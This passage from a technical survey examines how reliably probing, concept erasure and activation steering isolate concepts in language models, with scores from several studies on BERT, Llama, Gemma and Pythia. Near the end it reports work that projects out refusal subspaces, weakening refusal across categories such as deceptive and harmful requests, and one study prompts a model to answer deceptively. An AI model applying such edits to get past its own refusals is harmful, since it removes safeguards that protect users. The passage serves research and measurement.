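Canby and colleagues measured both ways a deletion can go wrong. They used BERT and sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where BERT should prefer "locks" to "lock". The target property is the grammatical number of the subject ("boy"), and the off-target property is the grammatical number of the noun nearest the blank ("keys"). They edited the activation at the blank, then checked the edit with validation probes trained on separate data in which the two properties were independent.

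Completeness measures how close the target's validation probe comes to the answer it should give after the edit. For a deletion this is an even split over the k possible values, and

completeness = 1 − δk/(k − 1),

where δ is the total variation distance (half the sum of the differences in probability). If the probe still gives "singular" a probability of 0.9, δ is 0.4 and completeness is 0.2. Selectivity is 1 − δ/m, where δ is now the change in the off-target probe's answer and m is the largest change possible. A move from 0.9 to 0.7 scores 1 − 0.2/0.9 = 0.78. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, so an edit that does nothing gets little credit for its perfect selectivity.

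The table gives the scores in BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable strength.

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP (deletes) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE (deletes) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep (reverses) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM (reverses) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| PGD (reverses) | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| AutoAttack (reverses) | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |

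RLACE searches for the smallest subspace whose removal stops a linear classifier from detecting the property. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP, but pushes the activation to the opposite value, for example from singular to plural. Three other methods also push the activation to the opposite value, but they follow the gradients of a neural-network probe. Past a certain strength, every method became less selective without becoming more reliable. No method was reliable in every layer; the gradient methods scored highest in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12.

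The deletions may have scored low on completeness partly because of how it was measured. An English subject is either singular or plural, so the validation probes were not trained on activations without grammatical number, and their outputs on such activations may mean little. Canby and colleagues suggest this explanation and see it as a problem with the idea of deleting a concept rather than with INLP or RLACE in particular. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since applied the same scores to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M. Its editing method reached perfect completeness, but FGSM was more selective on one grammar test.

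### Refitting the probe

Many current studies delete only the probe's own direction. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, argues that this usually removes no information. Suppose a model stores a yes-or-no variable y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first number. Deleting that direction leaves (0, y). The old probe no longer works, but a new one can read y from the second number without loss. If the rest of the model reads the first number, its performance collapses even though y is still available. If it reads the second, its performance doesn't change even though it depends on y. So a researcher can't infer whether the model needs y from either a large drop in performance or the absence of one.

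Jiang tested this on small networks of five types, including Transformers (the design behind most language models) and Mamba, a recurrent alternative. The networks learned three tasks: tracking whether a string of bits has so far contained an odd number of ones (parity), combining permutations of three objects, and counting how deeply brackets are nested. Jiang trained each of the 15 combinations of network and task four times. In 58 of the 60 runs, a new probe fitted after Jiang deleted the original probe's direction came within 0.02 of the original accuracy. In the Transformer trained on brackets, the deletion lowered task accuracy by nearly a third, but the new probe read the depth perfectly.

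Jiang then used INLP to erase as much as possible, up to 100 of the 128 dimensions, and compared the relative accuracy loss with that from deleting random subspaces of the same size. A loss of 1 means that the model has fallen to chance. On parity and permutations, deleting one direction had caused a loss of at most 4.9%. Erasing the INLP subspace caused losses between 0.78 and 0.98 in nine of ten combinations, while deleting random subspaces caused losses of at most 0.04. However, an appendix lists single-direction losses of 19% and 32% for two of the parity networks, which doesn't fit the 4.9%, so it is uncertain how much more damage erasing the subspace does than deleting one direction. Brackets were harder to test because deleting 100 random dimensions also did serious damage. With 32 dimensions, the Transformer's loss was 0.83 after INLP erasure and 0.04 after random deletion.

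Two pretrained language models, fine-tuned on the same tasks, gave similar results. On parity, erasing up to 256 of 768 dimensions lowered relative accuracy by 0.71 in Pythia-160M and 0.89 in Mamba-130M. Erasing random subspaces of equal size lowered it by 0.024 and 0.013. The erasure was incomplete, since only 4 of 16 runs across both tasks reached chance before the 256-dimension limit. On parity, new probes still scored 0.54 and 0.64 on average, where chance is 0.5. The losses varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia.

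The random control shows that these subspaces matter more than arbitrary ones, but not that they contain only the target concept. In a model that represents thousands of concepts, a 256-dimensional subspace will almost certainly include parts of others.

Some directions can't be tested by deletion because the activations hardly vary along them. Researchers often rescale each activation to the same spread before fitting a probe, then divide the probe's weights by the original spreads to return to the model's units. If the weights are (1, 1) and the standard deviations are 10 and 0.1, the direction becomes (0.1, 10). This direction lies almost entirely along the second activation, which barely varies, so deleting it has almost no effect whether or not the model uses it. In the pretrained Mamba on parity, the probe's direction had no more variance than a random one, and deleting it reduced performance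 by 0.02%. Jiang treats single-direction results as uninterpretable if the direction has less than three times the variance of a random one.

### Features the probe reads and features the model uses

Splitting a probe direction into smaller parts can show which parts affect behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) did this for a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model was told to answer deceptively while judging factual statements as true or false. Each activation h is approximately a sum of sparse-autoencoder features, h ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢ, where fᵢ is the strength of feature i and dᵢ is its direction. The score from a probe with direction w is therefore roughly Σ fᵢ(w · dᵢ).

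They ranked the features by |w · dᵢ|, which measures alignment with the probe, and by how strongly a small change in the feature affects the model's preference for "True" over "False". The two rankings had only about 12% of their top features in common. Deleting features of each type changed the model's answer at very different rates:

- Features high in both rankings changed 13% of answers with 16 features and 27% with 54.
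- Features high only in the probe's ranking changed 6%.
- Random features changed 1%.

The model always answered with a valid "True" or "False", so the changes don't come from a general breakdown. The probe-only features moved the probe's score far more than the shared features did (a relative shift of 0.24 versus 0.05).

The gap shrank on held-out statements, where deleting the shared features changed 12.2% of answers and deleting the probe-only ones changed 8.5%. Part of the effect also comes from how the features were selected, because the shared ones had to score high on a measure of influence over the output. That can't fully explain it, since deleting the features with the highest influence scores, chosen without regard to the probe, changed only 5.4% of answers. Deleting the full truth direction changed 18.1%, so the direction does affect the model's answers, but the features most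 closely aligned with it don't account for most of the effect. Deleting a different set of 16 features, chosen partly by how strongly each was active, changed 17.6%.

Tiwari and colleagues studied one layer of one model. They chose a probe without a regularisation setting because changing that setting in a logistic probe greatly changed its top features, while hardly affecting its accuracy.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) used circuit tracing to identify which sparse features contributed to a probe's score on a prompt and which contributed to the model's next token. In Gemma-2-2B, deleting the features found only in the toxicity probe's trace lowered the probe's average score from 103 to 41 without changing any next tokens. Deleting the features found only in the next token's trace changed every next token and left the average score at 102. Across four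 concepts, deleting the features found only in the next token's trace changed 92% to 100% of next tokens.

The split was weaker for truthfulness, where deleting the probe-only features changed a quarter of the tokens. In Llama-3.2-1B, this deletion didn't lower the truthfulness score.

The two experiments measured different behaviour. Tiwari and colleagues had the model answer "True" or "False", which depends directly on the concept. In one of Palit and colleagues' examples, a harassment report quotes a toxic message and the next word is "removed". Even if a deletion leaves this word unchanged, the model may still use toxicity later in the text. Palit and colleagues also made each of their four concept directions perpendicular to the previous ones before measuring the angles between them. They attribute the nearly perpendicular result to the model, but it is no evidence that the concepts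 are separate.

### Making a deletion result readable

A deletion supports a claim about selectivity only if several other measurements go with it.

1. Fit a new probe to the edited activations. If it still reads the target, a drop in performance shows only that the model was sensitive to the edit.
2. Delete random directions as well, in the same number and with similar variance. Jiang drew 10,000 random directions, kept the 200 closest in variance to the probe's, and found that deleting any one of them cost almost nothing.
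3. Measure the off-target concepts before and after, with probes trained on balanced data. Without this step, the experiment tests whether the model uses the direction but not whether the direction is selective.
4. Apply the same deletion to a classifier known not to use the concept. Any change in its answers is collateral damage.
5. Read and edit the same activation. In one common software setup, the last layer's saved activations have already gone through a final normalisation, while the edit applies to the values before it.

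A study also needs to fix its rule for choosing a layer in advance. On brackets, Jiang's probes reached perfect accuracy at several neighbouring layers of the small Mamba. Deleting the direction at one of these layers reduced performance by 12% to 14%, but deleting it at the next had no effect. In the pretrained Pythia-160M, the probe was most accurate at the last layer, but deletion reduced performance most four layers earlier. A study that deletes the direction only at the layer where the probe is most accurate could miss most of the effect.

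### Nonlinear and rebuilt concepts

Any guarantees that the erasure methods above offer cover only linear probes. Suppose the positive texts lie at −2 and +2 along some direction, in equal numbers, and the negative ones at 0. The class averages are equal, so LEACE changes nothing, yet a small neural network can separate the classes perfectly. The model's later layers are also nonlinear and could do the same. Jiang cites a 2022 attempt by Ravfogel and others to erase concepts nonlinearly, in which protection against one type of nonlinear classifier did not carry over to another.

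One of Jiang's parity runs may be an example of this. After INLP deleted 23 directions, new probes' scores fell to 0.514, but the Mamba network still solved the task as well as before. INLP deleted the directions at the last layer, where the network had little chance to rebuild the answer, so a nonlinear trace is the more likely explanation.

A model can recompute a concept that researchers delete at an early layer. Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time and trained new probes on the layers after it. The later probes lost 6 to 13 points when the erasure was in the first seven layers, and 17 to 46 points when it was in higher layers. The pattern reversed in a separate test with the words hidden from BERT, where erasure at the second layer did lasting damage. A model that uses a concept may therefore show only a small drop after an early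 deletion, because its later layers rebuild the concept.

Repeating the same deletion at later layers may not help either, because the directions change. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, followed difference-of-means directions for 17 concepts through 29 models. Across the layers where a concept takes shape, its starting and ending directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.285. *LEACE* proposes "concept scrubbing", which fits and applies a new eraser at every layer in turn. This prevents later layers from restoring the concept in linear form, but each additional eraser could also damage information that correlates with the target.

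## Tests that steer or swap a concept

Deleting a concept can leave the model with activations it never produces on its own, such as those for an English subject that is neither singular nor plural. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by changing the concept's value instead of removing it. They swap in the value from another text or steer the model, then measure the effect on the target concept and every other concept on their list. Repeating this for each concept fills an effect matrix, with a row for each concept they change and a column for each one they measure.

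### Swapping an attribute between two texts

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built an early benchmark of this kind from facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. A city, for example, has a country, a language, a continent, a time zone, a latitude and a longitude. To test a subspace that supposedly holds the continent:

1. Run Llama2-7B on "Tokyo is a large city" and save the part of the activation that lies in the subspace, at the last token of the city's name.
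2. Run the model on "Paris is in the continent of" and put the saved part in place of the corresponding part for Paris. The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia".
3. Make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be "French".

The Cause score is the share of prompts on which the target attribute takes the other entity's value. The Iso score is the share on which the other attributes keep their original values, averaged over those attributes. The Disentangle score is the mean of the two. The table gives this score in percent, at each method's best layer, for unseen entities and for unseen prompts.

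| Method | What gets swapped | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replacement | The whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | Directions of large variance | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Learned features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| RLAP | Subspace from an adversarial linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| DBM | Neurons chosen by training on swaps | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS | Subspace trained on swaps | 56.5 | 57.3 |
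| MDBM | As DBM, also trained to keep other attributes | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| MDAS | As DAS, also trained to keep other attributes | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The table lacks a baseline for these scores. Huang and colleagues generally kept only prompts that the model answers correctly, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0 on Cause, about 1 on Iso and about 50 overall. PCA and the sparse autoencoder scored below that baseline, and the probe's subspace scored about the same. Only DAS and MDAS, which are trained on the swap itself to find a subspace, beat it by more than four points.

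Widening the subspace generally raised Cause and lowered Iso, so a method can trade one for the other. Scores also depended on the layer. For the country attribute, the Iso score of MDAS rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, and the best overall score came at layer 16.

MDAS could separate language from continent, but not country from language or latitude from longitude. Those last two pairs were hard to separate with all five supervised methods. Since the methods have different training objectives, the difficulty probably comes from how Llama2-7B stores the attributes. Other entanglement came from the method used. Swapping the subspace DAS found for continent also changed the time zone 62% of the time, while swapping MDAS subspaces had much smaller effects of this kind.

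In Mueller and colleagues' summary of two later benchmarks, AxBench and MIB (both 2025), sparse autoencoders generally did worse than simple supervised methods such as probes and differences of means. Both benchmarks score one concept at a time, so they measure only the diagonal of the matrix.

### Steering one feature and measuring every concept

Mueller and colleagues also measured the rest of the matrix, using four largely unrelated concepts. Their grammar generated 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, labeled for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). To correlate two values, such as positive sentiment and science, they added more copies of sentences that had both.

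The steering experiments changed features of sparse autoencoders, not probe directions. Probes were used to measure the results. They were also used as a comparison in a correlational test, where they matched the concepts much better than the autoencoders' features did, unless two concepts were almost perfectly correlated in the training data.

The features looked well separated by the DCI-ES scores from the theory section. Disentanglement was high, meaning that most features tracked a single concept, and simple classifiers could recover every concept from the features. Completeness was low because each concept tended to occupy several features. A probe's accuracy generally kept improving until it used about ten of them. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected steering to be selective, and expected any failures to come from a feature moving its own concept too little.

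They tested this in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B:

1. For each concept value, such as "past tense", find the feature whose activity correlates with it most.
2. While the model processes a sentence, set that feature to five times its highest value in the training data and convert the features back into an activation. Add back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, so that its errors don't count as effects of steering.
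3. Let the model finish, and use probes at the last layer to measure the change in the log-odds of every concept value.

Let Sᵢⱼ be the change in value j after steering the feature for value i. Two ratios summarise the matrix:

selectivityᵢ = |Sᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Sᵢⱼ| and independenceᵢ = |Sᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Sⱼᵢ|.

Both sums exclude i and the other values of the same concept, so either ratio can exceed 1. Selectivity is computed along a row and compares a feature's effect on its own concept with its effect on the others. Independence is computed down a column and compares a concept's response to its own feature with its response to the features for other concepts. The table gives the means for three types of autoencoder at two levels of correlation between concepts in the training data.

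| Autoencoder | Correlation | Independence, Pythia | Selectivity, Pythia | Independence, Gemma | Selectivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

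A Top-K autoencoder keeps only the few strongest features for each activation, and an SSAE learns from the differences between pairs of texts. Mean selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, so in every setting the off-target shifts added up to more than the target's shift. The best single feature had a selectivity of 1.29.

The sum makes these numbers look a little worse than they are, because it covers seven to nine off-target values, depending on the concept. A selectivity of 0.25 therefore corresponds to a typical off-target shift of about half the target's, and 0.84 to about a seventh. A shift towards past tense is also a shift away from present tense, and the sum counts both separately. Even so, half the target's shift is a large effect on an unrelated concept.

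Correlated training data don't explain the result, since raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 improved selectivity in four of the six cases and reduced it in two. Mueller and colleagues point to a 2025 finding by Arad and others that the features that detect a concept in the input are almost entirely different from those that control it in the output. If so, we can predict little about the effect of amplifying a feature from how cleanly it detects a concept.

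The off-target shifts don't come from interactions between features either. Mueller and colleagues steered two features separately, added up their effects on a concept, and compared the sum with the effect of steering both at once. The sum explained 98% to 100% of the variance at strengths from 0.1 to 5. The effect of steering two features together is therefore predictable, but this doesn't show that either feature is selective. Any system that responds almost linearly would pass this test, however entangled its features were. For example, if steering a sentiment feature raises past tense by 1 and steering a tense feature raises it by 3, steering both could raise it by exactly 4, even though the sentiment feature also affects tense.

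Linear probes may be inaccurate on steered activations. A probe learns to cancel noise in the activations a model normally produces, and setting a feature to five times its usual maximum may push the activation well outside that range. Some of the change in the tense column could then be error in the tense probe, with no matching change in the text the model would write. Mueller and colleagues read the last layer because it is closer to the output, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. They also studied only two small models and artificial sentences.

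### Good readers and good levers

Because the steered units were features that had been chosen for detecting a concept, the low selectivity leaves open whether a different direction would have done better. Sadeghi and Becker varied the direction while holding the damage constant. Their family of directions runs from the covariance-adjusted probe to the difference of means, and a comparison at equal strength would be unfair because some directions disturb the model more than others per unit of length. They therefore defined a side effect

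K = average over neutral sentences of KL(p₀ ‖ p_T),

where p₀ and p_T are the model's next-token probabilities without and with steering, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two agree. They steered along each direction at six strengths and interpolated to find its effect at one fixed value of K.

In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, the best probes for truthfulness and sentiment reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. But when used for steering, the best probe direction for truthfulness changed the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did at the same K. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, and a direction between the two steered 27% to 56% better. The in-between direction's advantage probably came from a mismatch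 between the text used for the probe and the text used for the steering test, because it disappeared in two models and shrank in the third when both used the same kind of text.

Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model for both concepts, and the result held in 59 of the 60 combinations. For probing and for steering, they found the range of directions that scored within one standard error of the best. A combination counted if the steering range lay at or beyond the probing range on the side of the difference of means. This criterion is somewhat weaker than requiring that the best probe not be the best steering direction.

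Holding K fixed also doesn't show how steering affects any particular off-target concept. Two directions can disturb neutral sentences equally even when only one changes formality. In a separate experiment, Sadeghi and Becker steered the models towards "I don't know" on factual questions. At the fixed K, abstention rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on wrong answers that the models gave inconsistently, but by only 2 to 5 points on wrong answers that they repeated. It also rose by 1 to 7 points on questions they had been answering correctly, a side effect that does not show up on neutral text.

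Comparisons between steering methods are harder to interpret when the size of the side effects isn't held fixed. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards emotions and story genres using difference-of-means and probe directions. The difference of means affected unintended concepts less, but its largest effect on the target was also smaller. It worked when applied at one layer, whereas the probe direction had to be applied at seven layers at once because later layers undid the effect of steering at a single layer.

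Steering a concept can fail even at a layer where the concept is readable. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) found that a small neural network could usually recover the right answer to factual and arithmetic prompts from the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, but steering there had no effect. Steering worked only in late layers, where the answer could already be decoded with the model's own output weights. A row of zeros in the effect matrix may therefore mean that the layer was wrong, so researchers need to check the diagonal before concluding that the direction has no side effects.

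Sadeghi and Becker also asked whether the two roles carry over from one model to another. Models have activation spaces of different sizes, so they fitted linear maps between the spaces on 12,800 neutral texts with no concept labels. A steering direction δ is a displacement, and the map from model A to model B carries it forward:

δ_B = M_{A→B} δ_A.

A probe is a rule for reading A's activations, so to use it in B one first has to estimate what A's activation would have been. Since h_A ≈ M_{B→A} h_B plus a constant, the score w_A · h_A becomes (M_{B→A}ᵀ w_A) · h_B plus a constant, and the carried probe is

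w_B = M_{B→A}ᵀ w_A.

Across twelve pairings (six ordered pairs of models and two concepts), the carried probe kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the receiving model's own probe. For example, if the receiving model's own probe scored 0.97 and the carried one 0.90, the share would be 0.40/0.47, or 85%. The carried difference of means kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect, a smaller share than the probe's in 11 of 12 pairings. AUROC is compressed near its ceiling, which exaggerates this gap. On a scale that corrects for the compression, the probe kept 65% to 79%, a larger share than the difference of means in 9 of 12 pairings. Nine of the twelve pairings were inconclusive by the thresholds that Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance. The maps may also account for part of the loss in steering.

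### Side effects on other behaviours

With the concepts in a grammar, off-target effects are shifts in log-odds. People who deploy steered models care more about changes in behaviour, and Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, measured these on 17 datasets. They changed one of three behaviours (answering harmful requests, hallucination or bias) and tested all the others, including sycophancy, political views, moral judgement and reasoning. Their entanglement score is

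√[ (1/n) Σ (y_steered − y)² ],

where y is the score on an off-target dataset and n is the number of such datasets. Squaring the changes gives large ones more weight. With 16 datasets, one change of 20 points and 15 of zero give an entanglement of 5, while 16 changes of 2 points give 2. The formula also treats an improvement as entanglement, which is right for judging selectivity but not for judging safety.

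The tests applied five methods to three models, and two of the methods remove a direction instead of adding one. Social behaviours such as sycophancy and moral and political judgement changed most, with entanglement above 10 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B and around 5 in the other two models. Reasoning changed by less than 2 points. The largest single drop in a social behaviour was 76%. Steering against hallucination shifted Gemma-2-2B's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right, so the sign of an off-target effect can differ between models.

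Entanglement can also differ between directions for the same behaviour in the same model. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama away from making up facts, a direction from principal components also made it contradict supplied documents less often, while one from contrasting multiple-choice answers made it contradict them more often. Calling two concepts entangled without naming the direction is therefore misleading.

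By default, Siu and colleagues excluded candidate directions that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much. Without this filter, entanglement rose in most cases and often more than doubled. Steering only on prompts that met a condition reduced entanglement while keeping the intended effect for harmful requests. This approach worked poorly for bias, probably because the bias questions resembled the ordinary prompts that were not supposed to trigger steering.

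Results also depend on the test prompts. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé found that interventions that preserved a closely related behaviour on familiar kinds of prompt often failed to do so on unfamiliar ones. An off-diagonal zero therefore applies only to the prompt distribution on which it was measured.

Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, looked for a geometric source of such effects. For five categories of request that a model might refuse, such as copyright violations and deception, they collected matched pairs of prompts, one that led to refusal and one that led to compliance. They computed the difference in activations for each pair, subtracted the average difference, and used the two directions of greatest remaining variation as the category's subspace. Then they projected out one category's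 subspace and measured the change in every category's decision margin, log P(refuse) − log P(comply).

Off-target changes were often as large as the change in the target category, and they were asymmetric. In Gemma-2-9B, projecting out the subspace for deceptive requests affected the other categories broadly, while projecting out the one for harmful requests had more local effects. Sharma and colleagues measured the overlap between two subspaces as the average squared cosine of the angles between them. This measure is the same in both directions, so it can't explain the asymmetry. Some pairs with high overlap also barely affected each other. Large effects occurred mainly where overlap was high and the edited subspace also lay close to the directions that track the model's final decision to refuse or comply.

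This design makes large off-target effects likely. All five margins measure the same decision, so an edit that weakens refusal in general must change all of them. The overlap calculation removed the shared decision component, but the edits used subspaces that still contained it. The experiment shows that the categories share machinery for refusing, but not that unrelated behaviours are entangled. Sharma and colleagues also tested sycophancy and a separate set of harmful prompts, in models of up to 70 billion parameters, and report shared representations and asymmetric effects there too.

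### How side effects grow with strength

An effect matrix is measured at one steering strength, and its entries can change a lot at another. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) works out how steering effects depend on strength in a simplified model, where each concept is a separate set of words and the steering vector v is a difference of means. Steering adds αv to the activation, where α is the strength. Let M(z) be the average log-probability of word z in texts with the target concept minus its average in texts without it. Steering then multiplies the probability of z by e^{αM(z)} and rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1.

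As an invented example, suppose steering towards joy involves three possible next words: "ecstatic" with M = 2, "pleasant" with M = 1 and "wooden" with M = 0.

| Strength α | "ecstatic" | "pleasant" | "wooden" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

As steering gets stronger, the probability of "pleasant" rises and then falls. A word gains probability as long as its M is above the current average, and that average rises as steering shifts weight to words with high M. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that nearly every word's probability rises and then falls in this way, and that off-target words peak at lower strengths than target words. Only the words with the highest M keep gaining probability, so very strong steering makes the model repeat a few of them.

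The same algebra gives the cost in general performance. For small α, the increase in cross-entropy loss is approximately

½ α² × (the average variance of M over the model's predictions).

The increase in loss has no linear term in the steering strength α, so very weak steering barely raises the loss, and doubling a small α roughly quadruples the increase. At very high strengths the loss levels off, because the normalisation before the output limits the activation's size and the steering vector outweighs the prompt's contribution. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found both the U-shaped curve around zero and the plateau in eleven language models.

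Lowering the steering strength α reduces general damage relative to the intended effect but does not separate an entangled pair. The average effect on a named off-target concept has a term proportional to α, unless the concept's words happen to have the same average M as the rest of the vocabulary. At low strengths, halving α therefore halves both the intended effect and the off-target one, and their ratio barely changes. Park and others had earlier predicted that off-target concepts stay constant. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest that this holds for concepts nearly perpendicular to the steering vector, and that tests based on sampled text can miss a rise in the probability of words that are still too rare to appear.

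The useful range of steering strengths can be narrow. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, steered two reasoning models with difference-of-means vectors for mathematical concepts. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the vector for a general concept moved texts about a special case of it in the intended direction only when the vector's length was between 0.15 and 0.55 times that of a typical activation. Above that range, the text became incoherent. An effect matrix measured below the useful range shows no effects, and one measured above it has large entries everywhere. A single matrix can't show whether the strength was too low or too high, so a study should report the diagonal and off-diagonal effects over a range of strengths.

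### Effects that follow from meaning

Some off-diagonal entries should not be zero. In RAVEL, a perfect score for "continent" requires the edited model to place Paris in Asia but still in France. A model that also changed its answer about the country would lose points, even though its answers would be consistent. Likewise, making a story sadder usually makes it less happy, so a steering vector for sadness that also lowered the model's rating of happiness would have the same effect as editing the story.

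Bigelow and colleagues tested how far closeness in meaning accounts for off-target effects. They had Llama 3.1 8B read short stories and, after every sentence, rate the story from 0 to 10 for six emotions, six genres and six arbitrary concepts. From these ratings they built a map of each set, placing concepts close together if the model rated stories similarly on them. Distances in the emotion map correlated at 0.93 with those in a map based on human ratings of how pleasant and intense emotions are.

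Steering towards sadness raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. Across all pairs, the effect of steering correlated with distance on the map, at 0.65 for emotions and 0.42 for genres. When Bigelow and colleagues split the emotions into two groups, with happiness and surprise in one and the rest in the other, the average effect outside the target's group disappeared. For the arbitrary concepts, steering moved the target less and the other concepts more.

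This is reasonable evidence that much of the off-target movement among emotions is systematic, but weaker evidence that the movement is correct. The map and the steering effects both come from the same model's ratings, so they would agree even if the model wrongly rated sad stories as containing anger. The steering vectors also come from stories in which sadness and anger may occur together, and a difference of means picks up whatever accompanies the target. Either closeness in meaning or correlation in the data could therefore produce this pattern. The larger off-target effects among arbitrary concepts suggest that meaning isn't the main cause, since concepts without a clear common structure should then have interfered less.

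Mathematical concepts make it easier to tell the two explanations apart because their logical relations are exact. Every abelian group is a group, for example, so a text about abelian groups is also about groups, but a text about groups need not be about abelian ones. Gangloff built vectors for 201 mathematical concepts and checked whether they reflect this asymmetry. Texts scored higher on the vectors of closely related structures, but the scores did not reflect which structure includes the other. Texts about the special case scored higher on the general concept's vector than texts about the general concept scored on the special case's vector in only 54% to 59% of pairs, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

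The models represent the missing relation. A probe on statements such as "x is an abelian group" distinguished true statements from near misses, where x is a group but not an abelian one, with an AUROC of about 0.85 in the smaller model and 0.98 in the larger. The vectors therefore miss the relation because of how they are built. Counts of the words in the texts reproduced the distances between concepts as well as the vectors did, and once Gangloff subtracted what the word counts explained, the vectors no longer showed any relation to the distance between concepts.

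Because every abelian group is a group, steering towards "abelian group" should bring in "group", but steering towards "group" shouldn't bring in "abelian". If a vector encodes association but not implication, there is little reason to expect its side effects to follow this pattern. This inference goes beyond Gangloff's measurements, which covered steering for twelve pairs of concepts and not a full effect matrix.

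In other results, too, related meanings can't explain every off-target effect. No method tested in RAVEL could separate latitude from longitude, even though one does not imply the other. Language and continent could be separated, despite being clearly related. In the sentences that Mueller and colleagues generated, tense has no bearing on whether the subject is science or fantasy, so the off-target shifts there can't be correct consequences of changing the target concept.

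When two concepts are related, even a selective intervention on one can change the other, so a test shouldn't require zero change. Researchers could use rewritten texts to estimate how much change to expect. Suppose that rewriting a story to raise its sadness rating by 3 points also raises its anger rating by 1. If steering raises sadness by 3 points and anger by 2.5, the change in meaning accounts for 1 point of the increase in anger, and entanglement accounts for the other 1.5.

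## Counts of neurons and learned features that respond to several concepts

Many researchers expect a direction to be entangled before they test it, largely because of studies that count how many of a model's individual units respond to one concept and how many respond to several. A unit that responds to a single concept is usually called monosemantic, and one that responds to several unrelated concepts is called polysemantic.

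Studies differ in what they count as a unit. Some count the neurons of the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block in each layer of a language model. The MLP turns the activation into a longer list of numbers, one per neuron, and applies a nonlinear step to each number separately. It then multiplies each number by a fixed vector and adds the results back to the activation. Other studies count single coordinates of the activation itself, or the features of a sparse autoencoder. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) explain in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* why the choice matters. Because the nonlinear step treats each MLP neuron separately, single neurons are more likely to have a meaning of their own. Nothing comparable singles out the coordinates of the activation, so there is no reason to expect a concept to line up with one of them.

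### Sparse probing

Gurnee and colleagues used k-sparse probes, linear classifiers that use at most k neurons, to find neurons that predict features of the text, such as the language of a document or the tense of a verb. With k = 1, the probe uses only the neuron that best predicts the feature. They tested more than 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

Many neurons in the early layers were polysemantic, each firing on many unrelated word sequences. A few such neurons together can still identify one sequence. If one neuron fires on "social security" and "apple pie", and another on "social security" and "red tape", only "social security" makes both fire. In the middle layers, some neurons seemed to respond to only one broader feature, such as whether the text is Python code. Larger models needed fewer neurons per feature on average, although some features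 split into finer ones and many did not change.

Gurnee and colleagues did not claim to have proved that any neuron was monosemantic, partly because the result depends on the negative examples. In a probe for politicians, a neuron for people in general will do well if the negatives are only random words, and a neuron for anything political will do well if they are the names of other people. If a probe catches nearly every politician but also flags many other words, its neuron may be polysemantic or may respond to a broader concept that includes politicians.

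### Counting shared units

Sparse probing starts from a feature and looks for its neurons. To count how many units several concepts share, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, used a simple procedure:

1. For each concept, average every unit's activation over the examples of that concept.
2. List the 80 units with the highest averages.
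3. Divide the number of units that are on every list by the number that are on at least one.

They applied it to activation coordinates in Gemma-2-2B and to the features of two sparse autoencoders, one with about 16,000 features and the other with about 65,000. For four parts of speech (noun, verb, adjective and adverb), the overlap was about 38% in the model and 18% in the smaller autoencoder. With four lists of 80 units each, a 38% overlap means that 36 to 57 units appear on all four. The larger autoencoder had less overlap than the smaller one on all five datasets.

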